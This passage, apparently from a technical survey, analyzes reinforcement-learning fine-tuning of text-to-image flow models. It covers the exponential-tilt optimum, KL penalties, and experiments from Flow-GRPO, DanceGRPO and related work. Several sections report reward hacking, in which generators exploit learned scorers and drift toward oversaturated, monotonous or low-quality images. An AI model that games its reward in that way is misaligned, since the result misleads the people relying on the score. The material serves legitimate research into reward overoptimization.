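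## What the mathematics predicts for checks and for learned scores

All of these training methods change the distribution of images the generator produces. When the objective includes a KL penalty, the optimal distribution has a simple formula, so we can calculate what a check and a learned score would each produce if training worked perfectly.

### The optimal distribution

Take a single prompt. Let p_ref(x) be the probability that the base model generates image x, and π(x) the probability under the model in training. With reward r(x) and penalty weight β, training maximizes

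J(π) = Σ π(x)·r(x) − β·Σ π(x)·ln(π(x)/p_ref(x))

where the sums run over all possible images. The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the base model. Now define

p*(x) = p_ref(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x) = β·ln(p*(x)/p_ref(x)) + β·ln Z, and putting this into J leaves

J(π) = β·ln Z − β·Σ π(x)·ln(π(x)/p*(x))

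Only the last sum depends on π. It is the KL divergence between π and p*, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so p* is the only optimum. The result is well known. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains the same proof, and Passaro and colleagues use the formula for image generators and call it "exponential tilt".

The tilt multiplies each image's base probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. Suppose the base model draws four giraffes in 50 percent of images, three in 30 percent and two in 20 percent, with rewards of 1, 0.75 and 0.5. At β = 0.25 the factors are e⁴, e³ and e², and the shares become 78, 17 and 4 percent. Images with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies. If the base model makes nine photographs of four giraffes for every crayon drawing of them, so does the optimal model.

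In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, where the base model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that using a very weak KL penalty amounts to treating the evidence as "absolute truth".

A very weak penalty is still different from none. Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With a pass-or-fail check, many outputs tie for the highest score, and every way of dividing probability among them is equally good. A model that always draws the same correct picture then scores as well as one that draws every correct picture the base model could. The tilt formula gives the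 second model only when β is above zero.

### Conditioning on a pass

Let the reward be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and let p (with no x) be the share of base-model images that pass. The tilt multiplies the probability of every passing image by e^(1/β) before normalizing, so the new pass rate is

q = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

In terms of odds, training multiplies p/(1 − p) by e^(1/β). The KL divergence from the base model is

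KL = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

As β approaches zero, q approaches 1 and the second term vanishes, leaving −ln p. In this limit, the model becomes the base model conditioned on passing. Failing images have zero probability, and each passing image becomes 1/p times as likely. Korbak and colleagues describe the same limit for a chatbot that must never swear, where the ideal model is the original with the swearing outputs removed.

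SD3.5-M passes 24 percent of the position prompts. If every prompt had that pass rate, the numbers would be:

| β | New pass rate | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 98% | 1.30 |
| approaching 0 | approaching 100% | approaching 1.43 |

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. After training, Liu and colleagues measured a 99 percent pass rate on these prompts, which requires at least 1.36 nats. Easier tasks take less. SD3.5-M already passes 98 percent of the single-object prompts, and removing the remaining failures would take 0.02 nats.

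A model can therefore reach the maximum reward from a check at a finite KL divergence from the base model, −ln p, where p is the base model's probability of passing. Moving further from the base model cannot raise the reward.

### Scores without a ceiling

For a learned scorer, suppose the scores of the base model's images follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. Multiplying a bell curve by exp(r/β) shifts its center upward by s²/β and leaves its width alone. The KL divergence between the old and new curves is s²/(2β²), and eliminating β gives

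gain = s·√(2·KL)

The 1.43 nats of divergence that would raise a pass rate from 24 to 100 percent would raise the average learned score by 1.69 standard deviations. Another 1.43 nats would bring that gain to 2.39 standard deviations. The gain has no upper limit, but doubling it takes four times the divergence. If the earlier group with HPS v2 scores of 27.1 to 27.4 is representative, s is about 0.11, and raising the average by a full point would take 40 nats.

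*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that no policy can do better than this when the scores are normal. The proof uses a general inequality: the average of any function f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Setting f to t times the score's excess over its mean, then dividing by t, gives gain ≤ KL/t + t·s²/2 for every positive t. This bound is tightest at t = √(2·KL)/s, where it equals the formula above.

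Real scorers do have maximums. An HPS v2 score cannot exceed 100, and the highest score achievable for a given prompt is much lower. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, scored 50 images for each of 20 prompts with one learned scorer and found that the top of the range varied by prompt. They argue that using a single target score for all prompts causes reward hacking on prompts where that score is unachievable.

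Even if a learned score has a maximum, the KL divergence from the base model can keep growing. Restricting the base model to its top-scoring 1 percent of images gives a divergence of −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats, and restricting it to the top one in a million gives 13.8 nats. Unless many images tie for the highest score, optimization can always narrow the model to a smaller top fraction. With a check, all passing images tie, so the narrowing stops at p, the fraction of the base model's images that pass.

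A higher score may not mean a better picture. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this problem in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimized language models against the smaller reward models. The small models' scores eventually rose roughly in proportion to √KL, as the bell-curve formula predicts. The large model's score rose at first and then fell. With d = √KL, two curves fit the large model's score well: d·(α − γ·d) for picking the best of several samples, and d·(α − γ·ln d) for reinforcement learning, where α and γ are constants that depend on the reward model.

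Random error alone would not explain the fall. Suppose a learned score is true quality plus an independent error, both following bell curves of equal width. Selecting for a higher score then raises quality and error equally, so half of each gain in score is real and quality never declines. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors break these assumptions or some other mechanism causes the fall. One possibility is that optimization reaches outputs unlike any that the annotators compared.

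The number of human comparisons also limits the true gain. Aouad and colleagues show that with M comparisons, the gain cannot exceed s·√(2·ln(1 + 2fM)), where f is the fraction of all outputs relevant to a given prompt. Their experiments used up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the predicted growth with √(ln M) fit the results closely. For PickScore's 583,747 choices, the limit would be 5.3 standard deviations if every output were relevant to every prompt, and 3.1 if one output in 10,000 were. These figures are rough estimates, because the theory treats each output's quality as independent of all others, whereas a scorer can generalize from one picture to similar ones. Still, past some point, more optimization can only exploit the scorer's errors.

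### Advantages in a group of 24

GRPO works with advantages, not raw rewards. For a pass-or-fail reward, the group's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), with p now the pass rate in the group. A pass therefore has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a failure has −√(p/(1 − p)). For Flow-GRPO's groups of 24, this gives:

| Passing images | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
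| 1 | +4.80 | −0.21 |
| 6 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 23 | +0.21 | −4.80 |
| 24 | 0 | none |

A rare success or a rare failure has a large effect on the update. When all images in a group pass or all fail, the reward provides no signal, so only the KL penalty acts, pulling the model back toward the base model.

At a pass rate of 24 percent, only about one in 700 groups of 24 images is all passes or all failures. At 1 percent or 99 percent, 79 percent of groups are uniform in this way and are wasted. Partial credit makes such groups rarer when the pass rate is low, but not when it is high. Another remedy is to vary the group size. Liu, He and Li's survey describes SuperFlow, a method that generates more images for prompts whose rewards vary more. It outperformed Flow-GRPO using 5 to 56 percent of the training steps.

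Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out where GRPO leads with a pass-or-fail reward. He assumes that each round of training reaches its optimum before the next begins, and he leaves out clipping. The optimum of a round is again an exponential tilt of the base model, with the advantage in place of the reward. A pass and a failure differ in advantage by 1/√(p(1 − p)), so the pass rate p_n after round n satisfies

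p_n/(1 − p_n) = p_0/(1 − p_0) · exp(1/(β·√(p_{n−1}(1 − p_{n−1}))))

where p_0 is the base model's pass rate. (In practice a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

GRPO replaces the β in the plain tilt with β times the standard deviation, so the penalty is weaker than its nominal value. It weakens further as the pass rate nears 100 percent and the standard deviation shrinks. Starting from 24 percent with β = 1, the pass rate settles near 78 percent, compared with 46 percent under the plain formula. With β = 0.5, it reaches 97 percent after one round and 99.998 percent after two, compared with 70 percent under the plain formula. GRPO can therefore approach the base model conditioned on passing even when β is far from zero.

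Mroueh proves that if the pass rate settles, it settles above the base model's, provided the base rate is strictly between 0 and 1. A base rate of 0 stays at 0 because there is no success to reinforce. He tested the theory by training a small language model on school mathematics problems, and its success rate rose from 21 to 37.5 percent. Problems that the base model never solved barely moved, as predicted. On others, the success rate rose quickly to 100 percent or oscillated, which the formula also allows. But at the β of 0.1 he used, the formula would take a problem from 21 percent to practically 100 percent in a single full round. Real training stopped far short of its theoretical optimum, so the theory predicts the direction of change better than its speed.

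### Dividing by a tiny standard deviation

With a learned scorer, the training signal never vanishes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, attribute much of the reward hacking seen with such scorers to this. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, they write the GRPO gradient as the gradient computed from mean-centered scores, divided by the group's standard deviation σ. When the scores are nearly equal, σ is tiny, so dividing by it turns small score differences into large advantages, which they call an "illusory advantage".

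They trained FLUX on HPS v2, and the score rose throughout, but the images became heavily oversaturated from about step 160. With UnifiedReward, another learned scorer, the images drifted more slowly toward an unnaturally dark style. HPS v2's scores are also closer together within a group than UnifiedReward's, which fits the explanation, though two scorers are weak evidence for a trend.

Wang and colleagues' remedy for the small σ is to have a model compare every pair of images in a group and to use each image's win rate as its reward. They argue that this works because win rates spread out between 0 and 1. This explanation is incomplete, because GRPO standardizes win rates too. In a group of eight, their group size, a consistent ranking always gives win rates of 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, and advantages from −1.53 to +1.53. Eight nearly identical images therefore get the same advantages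 as eight very different ones. Ranking does reduce the weight of outliers. With raw scores, a single image far above seven equal ones gets an advantage of +2.65, while the top image in a consistent ranking gets only +1.53.

In a control experiment, Wang and colleagues converted UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates, which changed the objective but kept the scorer. The dark drift became much weaker, but the overall score on their prompt-following benchmark rose only from 63.6 to 64.3. The full method, which uses a dedicated comparison model, reached 69.5. Ranking seems to help with stability, but most of the improvement in following prompts came from the comparison model.

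### Errors near a perfect pass rate

The division by σ also applies to checks. When 23 of 24 images pass, σ is 0.2 and the one failing image gets an advantage of −4.80, equal in magnitude to the advantages of the 23 passes combined. That is useful if the image really is wrong. But as the generator improves, real mistakes become rarer while the checker still makes mistakes, so a larger share of these penalties falls on correct images.

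Suppose the generator has become perfect but the detector wrongly fails 1 percent of correct images. In 79 percent of groups of 24, every image passes and the group provides no training signal. The other 21 percent contain at least one false failure, so the remaining signal comes entirely from detector errors, with advantages nearly as large as a group of 24 can produce. This would push the generator away from whatever confuses the detector, perhaps overlapping animals or unusual styles, and toward plain, well-separated objects. The pass rate would rise slightly, and the pictures would become more monotonous.

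False passes also do harm because the tilt preserves the proportions among all images that pass the checker, including the wrong ones. Suppose the base model is right 24 percent of the time, and the checker misjudges 5 percent of correct images and 5 percent of incorrect ones. The checker then correctly passes 22.8 percent of all images and wrongly passes 3.8 percent. A model trained to a perfect score would be wrong in 3.8/26.6, or 14 percent, of its images. If the base model is right only 5 percent of the time, the figure is 50 percent. The error rate is highest on hard prompts because the base model produces more wrong images that the checker can pass.

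Both calculations use invented error rates and still need testing against measured ones. They also assume that the generator does not learn to produce false passes. A real generator might learn to do so during training, which would make the second figure worse.

### Choosing among base samples

If the ideal result of training is the base model conditioned on passing, there is a way to get it without training: generate images until one passes. The images obtained this way have exactly the distribution of the limit above. At a pass rate of 24 percent it takes 1/0.24, or about 4.2, attempts on average, and the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

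1 − (1 − 0.24)^n

which reaches 99 percent at n = 17. In this simple picture, training saves the user time and a checker but adds no ability. The tuned model gets right on the first try what the base model gets right within 17.

Picking the best of n samples also works with a learned scorer. The KL divergence from the base model is then ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.89 nats for n = 17, and the expected gain with normal scores is 1.79 standard deviations, close to the theoretical maximum of 1.95. With a pass-or-fail check, the divergence for the same 17 samples is only 1.36 nats because the check doesn't rank the passing images. Gao and colleagues used n up to 60,000, where the divergence is still only 10 nats. They found that reinforcement learning produces far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, since a model can also change in ways that have nothing to do with the reward.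 A trained generator's divergence from its base model may therefore be well above −ln p.

The figure of 17 attempts depends on every prompt having the same pass rate. Suppose half the prompts pass 46 percent of the time and the other half 2 percent. The average is still 24 percent, but at least one of 17 attempts succeeds for practically all of the first half and only 29 percent of the second, or 65 percent overall. If 24 percent of prompts always pass and the rest never do, extra attempts don't help. For a given average, resampling works best when pass rates are equal, because each additional attempt on the same prompt helps less than the one before.

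Uneven pass rates hinder training as well. A prompt with a pass rate of 2 percent has no successes in 62 percent of its groups, and always passing it would require a divergence of 3.9 nats from the base model. But training, unlike resampling, updates one network shared by all prompts, so what the network learns about "left of" from a dog and a bench may carry over to a prompt it has never got right. The formulas above omit this effect because they treat each prompt separately. The rise on position prompts from 24 to 99 percent could therefore mean that training made existing successes more frequent, or that it taught the generator arrangements it could not produce before. Measuring the base model's pass rate on each prompt, with many samples, would help distinguish these explanations.

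### A testable prediction

When the reward is a check and β is positive, every policy in Mroueh's sequence multiplies the base model's probabilities for a given prompt by one factor for all passing images and another for all failing images. The theory therefore predicts that, at any stage of training, the tuned model's passing images will match the base model's passing images for the same prompt in everything the check ignores, including visual quality and the mix of styles, lighting and viewpoints.

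The test needs no new training. One generates many images per prompt with the base model, keeps those that pass, and compares them with passing images from the tuned model. Comparing against all base images would be misleading because the passing ones may differ from the rest. For example, images with four clearly countable giraffes may have simpler backgrounds on average. Even perfect training should therefore reduce variety somewhat relative to all the base model's images, but not relative to those that pass.

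The prediction could fail even if the check is sound, because its other assumptions may not hold. The network may be unable to represent the tilted distribution, or training may not reach it. Korbak and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of failure from choosing the wrong target. The penalty used in practice acts on the sampling path, so it protects the mix of final images only indirectly. Runs with β = 0 have no penalty, so nothing in their objective preserves that mix. Partial credit distinguishes between more images than pass or fail does, but all images with full marks still receive the same reward.

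For a learned scorer, the mathematics predicts that tuned images will resemble the base model's highest-scoring ones. This becomes hard to check as training continues, because base images with comparable scores become rare. When the average score has risen by four standard deviations, only about one base image in 30,000 scores as high as the average tuned image.

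## Training experiments on flow-matching models

Flow-GRPO comes closest to a controlled comparison between checkable rewards and a learned scorer. Liu and colleagues trained SD3.5-M with the same algorithm on two checkable rewards, the GenEval rule with partial credit and the OCR reward, and on one learned scorer, PickScore. They ran each task with and without a KL penalty.

### One generator, three rewards

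The runs used 24 Nvidia A800 GPUs and images of 512 by 512 pixels. To save memory, training used LoRA, a common method that freezes the generator's original weights and adjusts only small matrices added to them. Each group had 24 images, and β was 0.04 for the two checks and 0.01 for PickScore.

For the object task, Liu and colleagues filled GenEval's templates with random combinations of objects and removed any training prompt that matched a test prompt, even with the two objects swapped. They favored the kinds of prompts that SD3.5-M handled poorly, so 12 of every 17 training prompts were about position or counting, and none asked for a single object. For the text task, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate 20,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts for signs.

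On the test prompts, the rewards came out as follows:

| Reward | SD3.5-M | Trained with KL penalty | Trained without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Text accuracy | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 | 23.41 |

On GenEval, counting accuracy rose from 50 to 95 percent. Accuracy on prompts for two objects in different colors rose from 52 to 86 percent, the lowest of the six prompt types after training. The overall score passed GPT-4o's 0.84. Under PickScore's formula, a lead of 1.59 points predicts an 83 percent chance that a user would pick the tuned model's image over the original model's. The three gains are in different units, so they can't be compared to determine which reward the generator learned best.

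To look for side effects, Liu and colleagues generated images for DrawBench, a varied set of prompts unrelated to the training tasks, and scored them with five models. One is the LAION aesthetic predictor, which DDPO used as a reward. DeQA rates visible distortions, and ImageReward, PickScore and UnifiedReward predict human preference.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
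|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (SD3.5-M) | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | no | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | yes | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| OCR | no | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
| OCR | yes | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | no | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | yes | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |

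Under both checks, removing the penalty lowered every score below the original model's. The scores fell most under GenEval, where DeQA dropped from 4.07 to 2.77. A counting rule doesn't reward sharpness or lighting, so without the penalty nothing in the objective preserved them. With the penalty, DeQA fell only to 4.01 and the preference scores rose slightly, perhaps because those scorers also partly reward following the prompt.

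Training on PickScore seems harmless by these five measures, with or without the penalty, but this result should be discounted because four of them overlap with the reward. One is PickScore, two others were also trained on human preferences, and the aesthetic predictor is built on CLIP, as PickScore is. Liu and colleagues also suspect that this overlap affects the result. Only DeQA measures something clearly different, and its score rose slightly.

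When the model was trained on PickScore without the penalty, its images converged on one style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. None of the five scores can measure this loss of variety, because each rates one image at a time. Liu and colleagues saw it by looking at samples and found that the penalty prevented it.

The runs without a penalty give a fairer comparison between the two kinds of reward than the penalized runs, because β is zero in all of them. In the penalized runs, Liu and colleagues tuned β for each task to keep the divergence small and nearly constant, so each reward is tested under its own best setting. GRPO standardizes rewards within each group, which removes their units, so a β of 0.04 is a penalty four times as heavy as one of 0.01. Even in the runs without a penalty, the prompts differ between the two kinds of reward, and the tables give a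 single value per setting with no spread over repeated runs.

Liu and colleagues argue from their learning curves that the penalty works better than stopping an unpenalized run early. The penalized runs improve more slowly at first but eventually reach about the same reward, with much better pictures. Stopping early would have preserved image quality only at a lower reward. They also acknowledge that the penalty lengthens training and that reward hacking still occurs on some prompts.

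### Other training methods on the same rewards

Liu and colleagues also compared GRPO with three other ways of learning from the same groups of images. Supervised fine-tuning trains the generator on the best image in each group. Reward-weighted regression trains it on all of them, weighted by a softmax of their rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favor the best image over the worst. Each alternative had an offline version, which always learned from the original model's images, and an online version, which switched to the current model's images every 40 steps.

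Flow-GRPO beat the other methods compared by a wide margin on both tasks, GenEval and PickScore. Online DPO came second, though its training could collapse when its penalty weight was too small. The ranking was the same for a checkable reward (GenEval) and a learned scorer (PickScore), so the advantage seems to come from the algorithm.

### DanceGRPO and its "binary reward"

For images, DanceGRPO trained on scores from neural networks, so it is not a second experiment on checkable rewards. It used HPS v2.1, an update of HPS v2, and the CLIP score, which is CLIP's measure of how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP learned from captioned pictures rather than human choices, but its output is still the reward. The "binary reward" that DanceGRPO lists among its five rewards is also based on these scores. It gives 1 to images with an HPS score above 0.28 and 0 to the rest. A second version uses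 a CLIP score threshold of 0.39.

The threshold gives a learned scorer one property of a checkable reward. Once every image in a group scores above 0.28, all of them receive the same reward and the training signal stops. But HPS still determines which images pass, so the generator still learns its biases, including its bias toward the handsome cat without horns. Xue and colleagues found that the generator could learn from this binary reward. They call the experiment preliminary and suggest that a multimodal language model might supply better rule-based judgments.

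Their main results cover two generators. The HPS and PickScore values here are the earlier ones divided by 100.

| Model | HPS v2.1 | CLIP score | PickScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.239 | 0.363 | 0.202 | 0.421 |
| trained on HPS | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.217 | 0.521 |
| trained on HPS and CLIP | 0.335 | 0.395 | 0.215 | 0.522 |
| FLUX | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.224 | 0.659 |
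| trained on HPS | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.230 | 0.561 |
| trained on HPS and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.228 | 0.687 |

Training FLUX on HPS alone made it noticeably worse at drawing the requested objects, and GenEval fell from 0.659 to 0.561. PickScore, another learned scorer, still rose, so it did not detect the decline. Adding the CLIP score as a reward raised GenEval to 0.687, above the original model's score, but reduced the HPS gain by nearly half. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, by contrast, HPS alone raised GenEval from 0.421 to 0.521, and adding CLIP gave almost no further improvement.

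The choice of starting model may explain the difference. Stable Diffusion 1.4 often leaves objects out or deforms them, so a better-looking picture is also more likely to contain something a detector recognizes. FLUX already draws most objects well, so further gains in HPS have to come largely from style, and the HPS annotators were told to put appearance ahead of fidelity when one image was badly formed. This explanation is a guess, because it rests on only two generators, which also differ in architecture and in their use of guidance.

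Xue and colleagues also had artists compare images from FLUX before and after training, using 240 in-house prompts. The artists consistently preferred the tuned version, which suggests that the higher scores partly reflected real improvements. However, comparing single pictures cannot reveal whether a model draws the same one every time. In the samples that Xue and colleagues show for a boy cycling on a country road, different seeds give similar images after training. They also note that models trained on HPS alone tend toward an unnatural, "oily" look, which adding the CLIP score reduces.

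On Stable Diffusion, with the learned scorer HPS as the reward, DanceGRPO reached 0.365, DDPO 0.297 and an online version of DPO 0.241. ReFL, which follows the scorer's gradient directly back into the generator, came close to DanceGRPO at 0.357. But ReFL needs a reward with a usable gradient, and a count of boxes has none, so ReFL can't be used when the reward is a GenEval check.

Xue and colleagues also sped up training by choosing which images to learn from. They generated up to 256 images per prompt and trained on only the eight best and eight worst. The reward rose faster per update than when they generated 16 images and trained on all of them, but each update required far more sampling.

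### Does the KL penalty matter?

Xue and colleagues left out the KL penalty because they saw "minimal performance differences" without it, but Liu and colleagues found that the penalty prevented serious damage. The two findings conflict less in practice than they seem to.

The damage Liu and colleagues measured occurred under the two checks. In their PickScore runs, removing the penalty changed the scores only slightly, and raised some of them. Had they trained only on learned scorers and looked only at scores, they too could have reported minimal differences. But their PickScore run without the penalty produced near-identical images from different seeds, and the samples from DanceGRPO show the same problem. The penalty seems to preserve variety under either kind of reward, but image quality mainly when the reward doesn't measure it.

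Other differences may contribute. The CLIP score, as a second reward, partly did the job of a penalty by keeping HPS from pulling FLUX too far toward one look. Xue and colleagues also show FLUX over only 300 iterations, while Flow-GRPO's object task takes well over 1,000 training steps, and a shorter run has less time to drift. (The two groups' iterations are not the same size, so this comparison is loose.)

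Later experiments mostly support the point about variety. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that the penalty clearly preserves diversity but somewhat reduces alignment with the prompt and with human preference. This trade-off looks much the same for Flow-GRPO as for the paper's own method. The outcome depends heavily on the penalty's strength, which alone could explain some of the disagreement, since a group that tries one weak setting will see little effect.

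A weak penalty can also improve the reward. In *Flow-DPPO* (2026), a version of FLUX was trained on four rewards at once: GenEval2, a successor to GenEval, and the scorers CLIP, PickScore and HPS v2. A β of 0.001 reduced early exploitation of the scorers and improved the final GenEval2 result without lowering any of the other rewards. This β is a fortieth of the one Liu and colleagues used for their checks.

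The worst failures come from the faster methods that train on re-noised images instead of sampling steps. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, tested several of them on SD3.5-M with the same object and text rewards. On the text task, DiffusionNFT reached an accuracy of 0.97, but its ImageReward on DrawBench fell from the original model's 0.87 to −0.81. A related method, Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM), also reached 0.97, with an ImageReward of −0.64. Flow-GRPO with its penalty reached a lower accuracy, 0.92, but its ImageReward was 0.95.

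Zhu and colleagues attribute this to drift. These methods measure each update against a recent copy of the generator, which changes along with the generator, so a series of small, permitted updates can move the model far from where it started. When Zhu and colleagues let the copy follow the generator quickly, the generator ended up writing plain text on flat backgrounds.

One remedy is a separate penalty for moving away from the original pretrained model. The penalty is multiplied by each image's reward, so it is strongest for images that already pass and leaves failed ones free to change. The method reached 0.92 on text with an ImageReward of 0.87, the same as the original model's, and 0.93 on GenEval with a slightly higher aesthetic score than the original. A stronger penalty generally gave better-looking images but slowed training.

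Besides a penalty, guidance can also protect image quality. When Zhu and colleagues ran AWM with guidance turned on, it kept a text accuracy of 0.96 and an ImageReward of 0.96, so high accuracy does not by itself require poor images.

The penalty can also prevent a model from improving on some prompts, which averages can hide. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) compares Flow-GRPO models trained with and without it. The two models have similar results for each type of skill, but their results on individual prompts differ. The model trained without the penalty had a lower pass rate than the original model on ten prompts, compared with one prompt for the model trained with it. However, the unpenalized model drew a purple bear in all 32 attempts, while the original and penalized models each failed all 32.

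The theoretical optimum doesn't explain why the penalized model failed to draw a purple bear. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) points out that the ideal penalized model can multiply a pass rate by at most e^(1/β). At the β of 0.04 that Liu and colleagues used, this limit is e^25, or about 70 billion, so even a one-in-a-million success could have become routine. If the penalized model used a similar β, it probably failed because its groups contained no purple bears to reinforce, and the penalty kept it from drifting far enough to produce one. The unpenalized result doesn't prove a new ability either, because a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts would still fail 32 times in a row 72 percent of the time.

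### Drift and diversity at equal reward

A run that ends with a higher reward has usually also moved further from its starting model, so comparing final models mixes the two differences. In an October 2026 study, Passaro and colleagues separated them by comparing models at the same reward. They trained SD3.5-M with RAM, the fast method described earlier, at several penalty weights with three random seeds each. For every seed, they took the first saved model to reach 0.95 or 0.96 on GenEval, or 0.96 on the OCR reward. For each of the other methods, they included a single model with a GenEval score of about 0.95.

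For each of 256 prompts per test set, every model generated 64 images from the same 64 starting noises. Passaro and colleagues measured diversity with DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgments of visual similarity. It turns each image into a vector of length 1, and diversity is the average over pairs of images of

1 − z·z′

where z and z′ are the two vectors. Identical images give 0.

Drift is the Fréchet distance between the tuned and original models' images for the same prompt. It compares the mean and spread of image features. For a single feature with means μ_1 and μ_2 and standard deviations σ_1 and σ_2, it would be (μ_1 − μ_2)² + (σ_1 − σ_2)². With only 64 images per prompt, its absolute size means little, but a lower value still indicates less change.

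| Model | Reward reached | Diversity, task prompts | Diversity, DrawBench | Drift, task prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | GenEval 0.63 | 0.302 | 0.274 | – |
| Flow-GRPO | GenEval 0.95 | 0.155 | 0.189 | 114 |
| DiffusionNFT | GenEval 0.95 | 0.109 | 0.143 | 144 |
| RAM, β = 3 | GenEval 0.95 | 0.184 | 0.214 | 113 |
| RAM with DreamSim term | GenEval 0.95 | 0.218 | 0.233 | 115 |
| SD3.5-M | OCR 0.59 | 0.258 | 0.274 | – |
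| RAM, β = 5 | OCR 0.96 | 0.192 | 0.252 | 137 |
| RAM with DreamSim term | OCR 0.96 | 0.224 | 0.281 | 136 |

The Flow-GRPO model that Liu and colleagues released has about half the original model's diversity on the GenEval prompts. It was almost certainly trained with the penalty, since its ImageReward on DrawBench is 1.01, close to the 1.03 they reported with the penalty and far from the 0.44 without it. Their samples had suggested that training on a checkable reward can reduce quality, that training on PickScore can reduce variety, and that the penalty prevents both. On these measurements, training on a checkable reward also greatly reduces variety, even with the penalty.

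Preference scores again don't reflect the loss of diversity. Passaro and colleagues tracked RAM with β = 1 during training on GenEval. In the first 30 steps, ImageReward on the GenEval prompts rose from 0.84 to 1.12, while diversity fell from 0.302 to 0.179. Adding learned scorers to the reward doesn't prevent the loss. A version of DiffusionNFT trained on GenEval together with PickScore and similar scores had by far the highest ImageReward in the study, 1.48, but a diversity of only 0.102.

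A heavier penalty helps up to a point. On GenEval, raising RAM's penalty weight β (which has a different scale from Flow-GRPO's) from 1 to 3 increased diversity from 0.163 to 0.184. At β = 1, the model's drift varied widely across seeds. At β = 4, every seed peaked between steps 170 and 240 and then got worse, and the average score never reached 0.95. Heavier penalties were workable on the OCR task, but the reward leveled off at 0.95 for β = 8 and 0.92 for β = 12.

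### Rewarding the distribution directly

Passaro and colleagues therefore kept the penalty and added a second term to each image's advantage, which depends on the other images the model is producing. They tried three versions. The DreamSim term simply gives an image more credit the less it resembles the rest of its group. The version based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions, also uses images from the original model:

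r(x) = (average distance from x to the tuned model's images) − (average distance from x to the original model's images)

The distances are measured between the generator's compressed versions of the images and raised to the power 1.75, and eight images from the original model are enough for each prompt. Suppose one image of four giraffes lies at an average distance of 3 from its group and 5 from the original model's images, while another lies at 4 from both. Their scores are −2 and 0. Both images have the right count and the same GenEval reward, but training now favors the second, which looks less like the rest of its group and more like the original model's images. The third version applies a similar idea to the mean and spread of image features, which the Fréchet distance also uses.

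At a GenEval score of 0.96, the DreamSim term raised diversity from 0.174 to 0.225, recovering about 40 percent of what RAM had lost relative to SD3.5-M. On the OCR task it recovered nearly half, and its diversity on DrawBench slightly exceeded the original model's. The other two versions generally reduced drift more but restored less diversity. All three increased the time per training step by less than 10 percent.

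The DreamSim result is somewhat inflated, because the training term rewards nearly the same quantity that the test measures. Passaro and colleagues reduced the overlap by training with one branch of DreamSim and testing with another. The MMD term uses no such network, and it still reached 0.200 at a GenEval score of 0.95, compared with 0.170 for RAM at the same β. So at least part of the recovery in variety is real. Much of the lost variety was also not necessary for generating correct images, since these models are just as accurate.

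### Do tuned images match the base model's passing images?

The theory predicted that a model trained on a check, with a KL penalty, would generate the base model's passing images in their original proportions. This roughly holds for picture quality. Training with the penalty on GenEval lowered the Flow-GRPO model's DeQA score from 4.07 to 4.01 and its aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.25. The prediction applies only when the penalty's weight, β, is positive, so the poor quality of the unpenalized run doesn't contradict it.

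For variety, the prediction appears to fail, although Passaro and colleagues compared tuned images with all of the base model's images and not just those that pass. Could the passing images alone be half as varied? For the DreamSim measure, the diversity of all images splits exactly into parts:

D_all = p·D_pass + (1 − p)·D_fail + p(1 − p)·g

where p is the pass rate, D_pass and D_fail are the diversities within the two groups, and g is the squared distance between the groups' average vectors. SD3.5-M passes about 80 percent of the prompts for two objects or for a colored object. If such a prompt has the average diversity of 0.302, and its passing images have only Flow-GRPO's 0.155, then the few failing images must be very unusual. With g = 0, D_fail would have to be 0.89, almost six times D_pass. If the failing images were instead no more varied than the passing ones, a failing image would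 have to differ from a passing one four times as much as two passing images differ from each other. A picture with one object missing or the wrong color is unlikely to be that different.

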